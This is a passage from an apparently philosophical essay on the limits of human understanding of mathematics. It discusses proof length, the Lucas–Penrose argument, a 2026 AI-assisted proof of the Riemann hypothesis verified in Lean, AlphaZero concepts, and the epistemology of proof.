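Differences in speed and memory may matter more than Deutsch allows. People can record the parts of a subject on paper without seeing how they depend on one another. They cope by treating a complicated thing as a single unit, as when a mathematician uses a theorem without rechecking its proof. This works only if someone can find suitable units. Otherwise a person might be able to check every part of an explanation but never see how it works as a whole. Technology could perhaps enlarge human memory, but then modified human minds would understand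 the subject, and people as they are now still would not.

### Theorems with enormous proofs

Mathematics has clear examples of truths that are out of reach from one starting point and easy to reach from another. *Peano arithmetic* is a standard set of basic assumptions about the whole numbers. Consider this statement:

> This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex of symbols.

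A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false. Peano arithmetic could then prove that it was false, because checking a particular proof is a finite calculation that can be carried out within Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic would therefore prove both the statement and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof, and the statement is true.

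The statement does have a proof in Peano arithmetic, which consists of checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none proves it. That proof would have far more symbols than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could write it down. But if we also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the previous paragraph is nearly a complete proof.

This is an example of the *speed-up theorem*, which the logician Kurt Gödel announced in 1936. It concerns a series of increasingly strong theories of arithmetic. The first deals only with numbers, the next also deals with sets of numbers, the one after that also deals with sets of those sets, and so on. According to the theorem, some statement that can be proved in n steps in a stronger theory takes more than 10ⁿ steps to prove in a weaker one. The same is true if 10ⁿ is replaced by any other function of n that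 a computer can calculate, however fast it grows. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reports that Gödel never published a proof and that other logicians later proved versions of the theorem. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's original claim, where the length of a proof is its number of steps, not symbols.

The logician Harvey Friedman found an example that is about tree diagrams, in which branches spread out from a root, rather than about its own proof. If the first tree in a sequence has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on, then an earlier tree will fit inside a later one as long as the sequence is long enough. In the theory that includes sets of numbers, there is a short proof that some fixed length is long enough. Peano arithmetic can prove this too, but the proof would have at least as many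 symbols as a tower of 1,000 twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of four twos equals 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits.

These results limit machines just as much as people. A machine that used only Peano arithmetic would need the same enormous proof, and no realistic increase in speed would help. Someone who had never thought of sets of numbers would be in much the position McGinn describes, since she could understand the question about trees but would have no practical way to prove the answer. Learning that one concept would be enough to let her prove it. If a machine found such a concept first, it could teach it to people, who would have to decide whether the assumptions that came with it were safe.

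### What more speed can buy

Gödel returned to the length of proofs in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. He asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. With ten different symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so a machine can't try them all. But if the number of steps grew only like n², 100 symbols would take about 10,000 steps. In that case, Gödel wrote, a machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

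Buss argues that no machine could reliably be that fast, because discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard for people and machines, even together. This is plausible, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, compare human mathematics to a narrow ribbon running through everything that is provable. They illustrate how fast the number of provable statements grows with a deliberately silly rule, joining every pair of statements from the previous step with "and". Ten statements become about 100, then 10,000, then 10⁸, then 10¹⁶. If a person could handle 10⁸ statements and a machine a million times as many, the machine still couldn't handle the 10¹⁶ in the next step. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore expect that people will always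 have unexplored directions left to them.

So much of mathematics is unexplored that no machine could know all of it. A machine could still be far ahead of people, because almost all of the unexplored statements are worthless, and a machine that could handle a million times more statements than people can might use that advantage to find the valuable ones.

### What a theory can't prove about complexity

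Chaitin also discovered a limit on what any machine can prove about K(x), his measure of complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. If x is a record of a million coin tosses, K(x) is almost certainly close to a million bits, but it may be impossible to prove that it is at least half a million bits.

Suppose a mathematical theory never proves anything false, and a program of 10,000 bits can search through all its proofs. The program is then changed to stop at the first proof that K(x) is greater than 500,000 for some particular string x, and print x. Writing the number 500,000 takes only 19 bits, so the new program is about 10,019 bits long. If it ever found such a proof, it would print a string that has been proved to need a program of more than 500,000 bits. That is a contradiction, so the theory contains no such proof for any string, even though K(x) is greater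 than 500,000 for almost every record of a million tosses.

If the search program is N bits long, the theory can't prove that any particular string has a complexity much greater than N. A machine with a larger theory would have a higher limit, but every machine that works from a finite theory has some limit, and so does a person if her reasoning follows a program of finite length.

This limit is also a problem for people who think a subject is too complicated for humans ever to understand. If a string is very complex, nobody can prove that it has no simple explanation. So these people may be right, but if they mean complexity in Chaitin's sense, they usually can't prove it.

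### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's work to argue that people can understand things that no machine can. Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed his own version in books in 1989 and 1994. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose a program F produces exactly the statements about numbers that some mathematician can prove.
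2. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, if F is consistent, there is a true statement G that F never produces. In effect, G means "F never produces this statement".
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So she can prove something that F can't produce, which contradicts the first step. No program can match her.

The standard reply is that the third step assumes too much. The mathematician can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If F captured all her mathematical reasoning, it would be extremely complicated, and she would have no obvious way to rule out a contradiction in it. Experts can miss contradictions even in short systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation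 for arithmetic on a few axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose thinks mathematicians can know that their methods are sound. Perhaps they can in a general way, but that doesn't mean a mathematician shown a huge program F would know that it is consistent. She might not even recognise F as a description of her own reasoning. A machine that trusted F could also assume that F is consistent and then prove G. It would then have a new statement it couldn't prove, just as she would.

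Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are questions about whole numbers that no human mind could settle. Deutsch's view that thinking is computation suggests the second, at least for a mind that follows a fixed program and never contradicts itself. Deutsch could accept this and point out that machines would have similar limits. But minds with different programs may have different limits, so a machine might settle a question that people couldn't settle with their own assumptions.

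### Four senses of "cannot understand"

When someone says that people cannot understand a subject, she may mean any of four things:

| What people can't do | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Represent it | For rats, prime numbers; for people, perhaps McGinn's property P | A new way of forming concepts |
| Survey it in a lifetime | A proof with a googolplex of symbols | A shorter proof from stronger assumptions |
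| Discover it unaided | A theorem whose main idea would never occur to anyone | A teacher or machine that supplies the idea |
| Find it intuitive | The tesseract, quantum mechanics | Practice and metaphors, up to a point |

As McGinn defines cognitive closure, a mind is closed to a subject only if it cannot represent it, and no human example is uncontroversial. Closure is also hard to test for. If a machine tried to teach people a theory and they kept failing to answer new questions about it, they might be closed to the theory, or the machine might be a bad teacher. The case for closure would be stronger if many different explanations failed and people made no progress, rather than slow progress.

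Some things are too large for a person to survey in a lifetime. Someone who read a line of proof every second for 16 hours a day would get through about 1.5 billion lines in 70 years, so she couldn't finish a proof of two billion lines. A computer could check it for her, and she would then know that the theorem was true without understanding why. A shorter proof might exist, and a single new concept might be enough to find it.

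Machines could surpass people most easily in discovery, where being surpassed would also take the least away from human understanding. Most mathematicians could never have thought of Zagier's one-sentence proof, but they can still learn it. People may also understand a theory that they never find intuitive. A physicist who can't picture an electron in two places at once may still know what would happen if she changed the experiment, and why.

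## Machine proofs and strategies that people cannot yet explain

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model. Within a day other mathematicians confirmed the proof was correct, but nobody could fully explain how it worked. Alpöge said he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

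The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln n for every whole number from 2 to a million therefore gives an estimate of how many primes there are below a million. The estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, so it is off by 129. The Riemann hypothesis implies that once x is above a few thousand, the error in the estimate for primes below x always stays under about

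√x × ln x / (8π).

For a million, this limit is about 550. For 10²⁰, it is about 18 billion, which is tiny compared with the 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the *zeta function*. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the function (an input that makes it equal 0) is a complex number with real part ½. The size of the error depends on these zeros. A single zero with real part 0.6 would sometimes make the error grow roughly as fast as x to the power 0.6, which eventually exceeds the limit.

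### Checking the proof in a day

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of an ordinary paper, along with a four-page note that doesn't contain the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

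Nobody had to read the code to check it, because Lean has a small core program, the *kernel*, that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. But people do have to check that the final theorem states what was intended, since the kernel would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they dealt with both problems. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the library's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, as long as standard set theory is sound.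 In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded one checker finishing the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

The proof soon got much shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and six kernels had accepted it by the next day. A "readable" edition is about four times as long.

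### What people can explain so far

People can already describe the proof's overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well.

The hard estimate shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes can't rise much above √x anywhere in certain ranges, such as from a million to a billion, and that such ranges exist arbitrarily far out. Next, the proof shows that a zero with a real part greater than ½ would make the sum exceed this bound, so there are no such zeros. Finally, it uses a symmetry that Riemann knew about. The relevant zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so if there are none on the right, there are none on the left either, and all of them must lie on the line.

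The hard part is proving the ceiling, which the proof does with a chain of about √x *theta lifts*, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Theta lifts are a standard tool, but when x is a trillion, the chain would have about a million of them. Alpöge was trying to adapt a method that works for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and he credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain.

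Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It is meant to be an account in the style of traditional number theory, and it works through the simplest case in full. However, it only reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses, proves none of them outright, and relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which considers a sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, but it also doesn't derive the crucial arithmetic bound.

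So the written explanations stop at roughly the same point, showing why the ceiling would imply the Riemann hypothesis but not yet why the ceiling holds. The number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded in to hear him.

Two weeks is a very short time for this sort of work. When Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, teams of mathematicians wrote long accounts to check it and fill in the details. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October human experts had also come to understand another recent AI proof, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker claim that the error grows no faster than x raised to some fixed power smaller than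 1.

### Why reading every line isn't enough

At five seconds a line, reading 17 million lines would take about 23,600 hours, or more than eleven years of 40-hour weeks. The 76,000-line version would take about 106 hours, or less than three such weeks. But a proof can get shorter without anyone learning why the theorem is true, and the longer edition of this proof is the one meant for readers. Chaitin, who thinks comprehension is compression, might still call the shortening a great advance in understanding.

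As with Zagier's one-sentence proof, a reader could confirm every line and still not understand the argument. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, has a small example that shows what would be missing. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 4² + 7². This always happens, and one line of algebra proves it:

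(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who multiplies out both sides can check this. But it remains a mystery why anyone would think of ac − bd.

Avigad's other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b². It is easy to show that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, so 5 × 13 = 4² + 7². The strange expressions in the first proof come from multiplying two of these numbers.

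The second proof also helps with new questions. Suppose someone asks whether the same is true of numbers of the form a² + 2b², such as 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1². A person who has only checked the algebra in the first proof has no obvious place to start, but a person who understands the second can replace i with the square root of −2 and see that it is. For example, 3 × 11 = 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

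Avigad therefore thinks a theory of mathematical understanding should be about abilities, whether a student, a community or a neural network has them. One could test someone's understanding of the Riemann proof with the Davenport–Heilbronn function. It has much the same symmetry as the zeta function, but mathematicians have known since 1936 that some of its zeros are off the line, so the proof must fail at some step when applied to it. Someone who understands the proof should be able to identify that step, but reading all 76,000 lines wouldn't guarantee that ability.

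### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, which a computer then checked. Some people asked whether a proof that no mathematician could survey was really a proof.

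The mathematician William Thurston thought this controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Later events suggest that he was right to separate understanding a proof from knowing that its result is true. A simpler proof in 1997 still used a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a general-purpose proof checker could verify, which made it much harder to doubt the computation but did not explain the result.

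The four-colour proof is an imperfect precedent for the Riemann proof. Gamburd (2026) points out in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that people devised the four-colour proof's strategy, and that everyone agreed the computer's part was tedious rather than deep. The parts of the Riemann proof that people still can't explain include the central estimate.

Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, builds on this view. In August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, he warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He describes five stages that a solution should go through. By early December, the Riemann proof had got about this far:

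| Tao's stage | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a proof | Finished |
| Someone verifies it | Finished within a day |
| Someone explains it clearly | Finished for the outline, not for the central estimate |
| Other mathematicians digest it and use its ideas | Just starting |
| It becomes part of the textbooks | Not started |

Tao argues that mathematicians could once aim at solving problems and trust that the other stages would follow, because nobody could solve a hard problem without learning something they could pass on. AI breaks this connection, so proofs may now pile up faster than people can absorb them, which he calls "proof indigestion".

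Tao doubts that better writing by AI systems would completely solve the problem. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the difficulty is, and a very smooth text may hide it. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers, which he found very frustrating. But many other readers probably got frustrated with Bourgain's papers and gave up. A system that could answer a reader's questions might make up for some of the missing clues.

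Tao considers the last stage the most valuable, and the one AI can help with least. Sernau's rewrite is some evidence against the second claim. A first proof normally has to get much simpler before it can go into a textbook, and in this case much of the shortening took five days. But a textbook also needs the right concepts, and nobody yet knows whether the short version has them.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make the stronger claim that proofs should be intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp the ideas in them and pass them on. In their view, proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since in principle anyone can check a proof alone. They accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that formal proofs are better at establishing certainty. But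 they think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof.

Their point about relying on someone's word is good, but it applies only partly to Lean. A mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because several kernels verified the proof is a little like Andy, who believed that bacteria cause ulcers because every expert told him so. She has good evidence that the hypothesis is true but no idea why. Unlike Andy, she can run the check herself, and the 76,000-line version is short enough for a determined person to read. It is simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the hypothesis and that people don't yet understand the proof than to require that a proof be intelligible. Under that requirement, the same file would gradually become a proof as people came to understand it, which is an odd way to use the word.

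Other people value the truth itself, whether or not anyone can follow the proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...". All of those results are now established. He also compares mathematics to art, which can have value even if it has no use.

One such result concerns a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. To find out whether a number n is prime, a computer does a quick calculation with 2, then with 3, and so on. If n isn't prime, one of these calculations will reveal it, but nobody could prove how soon. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, the computer never has to go beyond 2(ln n)². For a number with 100 digits, that is about 106,000 calculations. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised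 hypothesis, so the test is now certain to give the right answer within that limit, and programmers can rely on it even if they don't know what a theta lift is.

This is a real benefit, and it is unfair to call it an "empty triumph". But the programmer only needs the hypothesis to be true, while a mathematician trying to solve a related problem needs to know how the proof works. Thurston observed that people new to computers might print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they really wanted to understand the primes instead. A list of true theorems would probably disappoint mathematicians in much the same way.

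### What the proof shows about Claude

Wentworth's sceptic doubted that language models have a single picture behind their proofs, because a symbol in them would mean one thing at the start and something incompatible later. That doesn't happen in the Riemann proof, but Lean would have rejected the proof if it had. The finished proof's consistency is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude would have been consistent without Lean.

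Suppose someone draws from Wentworth's bag of map pieces, and an inspector compares all the drawn pieces and puts back any that can't belong to the same map. The remaining pieces will form a consistent map even if the person holding the bag never pictured the whole.

Lean could not have guided Claude's choice of steps, though, because it accepts any valid step, however pointless. Pointless theorems multiply very quickly, as Barkeshli and colleagues' rule about "and" shows. Almost none of the routes that Lean would accept lead to the Riemann hypothesis, so something had to choose a good one, and luck isn't a plausible explanation.

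Alpöge chose which method to adapt. But Claude seems to have had some picture of the whole argument, because its suggestion about the number of theta lifts connects the size of the sum over primes with the construction meant to control it. Still, this is one suggestion, reported by Claude's collaborator, and a system that makes many suggestions will sometimes make a brilliant one.

The length of the first version may suggest the opposite. It was roughly 150 times as long as the compact edition, as one might expect if a system had produced thousands of pieces separately and proved similar things repeatedly. If Sernau and Claude shortened it by noticing that many pieces served the same purpose, rather than mostly by writing the same steps more concisely, the change is like replacing the three separate proofs in Aristotle's triangle example with one proof that covers every triangle.

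People need outside checks too. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer suspected a hidden mistake and advised him to put the argument into Lean. When he tried, he found that the whole argument depended on a claim he had passed over and had not proved. So Claude's use of Lean doesn't show that it lacked a coherent picture.

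The result therefore leaves the sceptic's charge open, but it does show that a language model with a reliable checker can do work that many people would have expected to need a coherent picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that the same methods should work for anything one can definitely test. Much of philosophy and everyday life, however, has no such test.

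Researchers could learn more about Claude itself by giving it the proof but no access to Lean, and asking where the argument fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function. They could then check whether its answers to follow-up questions are consistent with one another.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Yates compares the Riemann proof to Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later admired it. Board games are a useful comparison because people have had longer to learn from machines that beat them.

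AlphaZero, a later program from the same company, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find out whether AlphaZero had concepts that human players lacked, and whether people could learn them.

AlphaZero explores several lines of play when it chooses a move. Schut and colleagues first compared its activations along the line it chose with those along worse lines, and looked for patterns that were consistently stronger in the chosen line. Each pattern they found was a candidate concept.

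Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the candidate patterns. To count as new, a pattern had to fit AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games. To test whether a pattern could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the pattern only if this helped the weaker version choose AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind.

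Finally, they tested the concepts on four top grandmasters. Each player tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The players may also have improved because they had practised on strange positions and learned to expect strange answers. A larger study could test this by giving half the players unrelated AlphaZero positions and checking whether they improve as much as the others.

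The study is also better evidence about discovery than about the limits of the human mind. The grandmasters seem to have learned ideas that had not occurred to human players in centuries of chess, which suggests that human minds are capable of using those ideas. But Schut and colleagues had already discarded every pattern that the weaker network couldn't learn. If AlphaZero has concepts that people can't grasp, they may well have been among the discarded patterns.

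### Concepts without human names

*Xeno-representations* are internal distinctions that a model makes and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) coined the term and proposes looking for them in language models. Researchers might be able to locate one, tell when it was active, and measure how altering it changed the model's answers, without being able to say what it meant. Most methods for studying models would miss it, because they start with a human concept, such as deception, and search for a match.

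One of their arguments is that there are far more possible distinctions than descriptions. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states. Any set of those states counts as a property of the units, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. There are only about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so almost none of the properties has a description that short.

The argument is correct but shows little, because it applies equally well to ten light switches. The important question is whether trained models use any of the distinctions that people can't describe, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that this is an empirical question. They propose experiments but don't report finding a xeno-representation. Even if researchers found a pattern they couldn't interpret, someone might explain it a year later, which is the same difficulty as with McGinn's property P.

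### Whether verification will outrun comprehension

Gamburd thinks machines will soon produce proofs with so many cases and connections that no one could take them in during a lifetime. His example of a proof that is merely unread is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It came out in September 2026 with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When he wrote, nobody had publicly said that they had read all of it, though a person presumably could.

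His reason is that developers train the systems with a proof checker, which automatically and reliably rewards every correct proof equally, whether or not anyone could follow it. Nothing in the training therefore favours proofs that people can read.

That is a good reason to expect unreadable proofs, but developers could change the reward. They could easily reward proofs with fewer lines, though the readable edition of the Riemann proof shows that the shortest version isn't always the clearest. Schut and colleagues' teachability test suggests a better reward. A developer could give a proof to a weaker model and reward the explanation that most improved that model's answers to new questions about the argument. What helps a weaker model may not help a person, but it is probably a better guide to what people can understand than whether a kernel accepts the proof.

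Gamburd also exaggerates how new the problem is. He writes that for three centuries, apart from a few contested exceptions, mathematicians understood everything they certified. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui points out that no referee read all of it. People understood the parts, but perhaps nobody had the whole proof in mind.

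Gamburd describes a test that the mathematician Peter Sarnak proposed to see whether a machine can do mathematics without human theories. The machine would be given no outside data or mathematics, just as AlphaZero was given no human games, and would have to determine whether a famous conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. Sarnak expects it to fail because he thinks such results depend on the theories mathematicians have built. If it succeeded, people might know that important statements were true without understanding why.

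Claude didn't take this test, because it had learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics. The hard part of the Riemann proof uses theta lifts, Galois representations and other tools that number theorists already teach their students. Of the four senses in which people might be unable to understand something, only the failure to discover it unaided clearly applies to this proof. The compact version is short enough to survey, and nobody has found a step that requires a concept people lack. There would be reason to reconsider this conclusion if number theorists still relied on Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses after years of work.

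## Whether success in mathematics carries over to philosophy and the world

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without observing anything, and a small program could check every step. Most questions outside mathematics can't be settled this way. To learn about the world, a person or a machine needs premises that observation supports, since good reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions. Philosophers also have no agreed test of whether an argument has succeeded. An AI system could therefore be better than any mathematician at proving theorems and still be a mediocre physicist or philosopher.

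### Geometry and the shape of space

For two thousand years Euclid's geometry was the standard example of certain knowledge. Its axioms imply that the angles of any triangle add up to 180 degrees. One axiom amounts to saying that through any point not on a straight line there is exactly one line parallel to it. In the nineteenth century mathematicians assumed instead that there was more than one, and got a geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Eugenio Beltrami showed in 1868 that this geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, so we can't work out by logic alone which of the two describes physical space.

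Euclid proved only that if a space satisfies his axioms, the angles of its triangles add up to 180 degrees. To apply this to a real triangle, we also need the premise that real space satisfies the axioms. According to general relativity it doesn't, because mass curves space. If three spacecraft surrounded the Sun and shone lasers at one another, the angles of their triangle would add up to slightly more than 180 degrees. Astronomers found early evidence for the theory during an eclipse in 1919, when they measured how much the Sun bends starlight. The result was close to Einstein's prediction, which was twice the Newtonian one because it included the effect of curved space.

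The measurement alone didn't refute Euclid's description of space. Henri Poincaré had pointed out that people could always keep Euclid's geometry by supposing that something distorts light and measuring rods. Physicists prefer curved space because nobody has separate evidence of such a distortion, but this preference is a judgement about which explanation is better. A machine that had proved every known theorem of both geometries would still need observations of the sky, and would then have to make the same kind of judgement.

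### How a proof differs from strong evidence

Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, discuss a case that suggests proofs aren't always more reliable than observations. The Miller–Rabin test, a randomised relative of Miller's test, checks whether a number n is prime by picking another number at random and doing a quick calculation with it. If n isn't prime, the calculation reveals this at least three times out of four. A number that isn't prime therefore has at most a (1/4)²⁰ chance of passing 20 rounds, which is less than one in a trillion. A long human proof is much more likely to contain a mistake, yet mathematicians don't count the test as a proof.

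The philosopher Kenny Easwaran's explanation is that a proof has to be *transferable*, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. With the randomised test, she must also trust that whoever ran it chose the numbers at random. Experiments require similar trust. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) notes that mathematicians like to boast of this contrast with the natural sciences. He calls the boast a "convenient lie" because they don't write their proofs in the fully explicit form that David Hilbert defined a century ago. Lean has made the boast more accurate.

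Tanswell and Berg argue that a language model's proofs can't provide proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes, because nobody can be sure that it uses the same concepts as mathematicians. They don't think checking by people or computers would solve this. The worry seems small for a formal proof, since Lean's definitions fix what the theorem means regardless of what happens inside the model. It is bigger in philosophy, where no shared library of definitions fixes what "free" or "knows" means from one page to the next.

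### Benacerraf's dilemma

Even in mathematics, it is hard to say what makes the axioms true and how anyone knows that they are. In *Mathematical Truth* (1973), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf compared the sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) The sentence about cities is true because those cities exist. If the sentence about numbers works the same way, it is true because those numbers exist. But numbers have no location and don't cause anything, and Benacerraf assumed that people can know about a thing only if they have some causal connection to it. On this view, it is easy to explain what makes mathematical sentences true, but not how anyone could know that they are.

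The alternative is to say that a mathematical statement is true if it follows from accepted axioms. This makes mathematical knowledge easy to explain, because people can find proofs. But "there are" now means different things in the two sentences, and someone still has to explain why following from axioms makes a statement true. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this harder, since some truths about whole numbers don't follow from the axioms.

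Many philosophers have since rejected the assumption that knowledge needs a causal connection. Hartry Field restated the problem without that assumption, which makes it much harder to dismiss. He asked why mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are so often true if numbers exist but don't influence anything.

The dilemma applies to people as much as to machines, because nobody has ever seen or touched a number. A text-only model's lack of senses is therefore less of a disadvantage with numbers than with coconuts, so its success with numbers is weak evidence about how it would do with coconuts.

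Mathematics also has questions that no proof from the standard axioms can settle. One is the *continuum hypothesis*, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that no one can prove or refute it from the standard axioms, if those axioms are consistent. Set theorists disagree about which new axioms to add, and some doubt that the question has a right answer. A faster machine could explore the consequences of each proposed axiom, but someone would still have to decide which to accept.

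### Believing mathematics because science uses it

W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam offered a way out of Benacerraf's dilemma. They argued that people should believe in whatever their best scientific theories require. Physics requires numbers, so people should believe in numbers for much the same reason they believe in electrons. If this is right, observation supports mathematics too, and mathematics differs from science only in degree.

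Field tried to show that physics can do without numbers. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980) he restated much of Newton's theory of gravity using only relations between points, such as one point lying between two others. Critics doubt that he could do the same for quantum mechanics. Penelope Maddy argued that a successful calculation doesn't show that scientists believe everything in it, because they use mathematics in assumptions they know to be false, such as that the sea is infinitely deep.

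The history of geometry seems to me a bigger problem for the argument than either objection.

Mathematicians kept all of Euclid's theorems when physicists gave up his description of space, because observation decided only which geometry applies to space. The argument may still give people some reason to accept the axioms that science relies on, but it hardly explains why they are more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than of any theory in physics.

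### What theorem provers found in Gödel's argument for God

Some philosophical arguments are precise enough for a computer to check. Around 1970 Gödel shared an argument for the existence of God, and the logician Dana Scott wrote down a slightly different version. It uses *modal logic*, the logic of possibility and necessity, and an undefined notion of a "positive" property. Scott's version makes five assumptions:

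1. For every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

Suppose that a property P is positive but nothing could have it. Then P implies every property, including its own opposite, since there could be no counterexample. By assumption 2 that opposite is positive too, which assumption 1 forbids. So for any positive property, something could have it, and in particular there could be a God-like being. By assumption 5, such a being would exist necessarily. In many modal logics, whatever is possibly necessary is true, so a God-like being exists.

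From 2013, the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo analysed the argument with theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, and related programs that search for counterexamples:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from Scott's assumptions? | Yes, even in a weaker modal logic than the one critics had objected to |
| Are Scott's assumptions consistent? | Yes |
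| Are the assumptions in Gödel's own manuscript consistent? | No |
| What else do Scott's assumptions imply? | Whatever is true is necessarily true |

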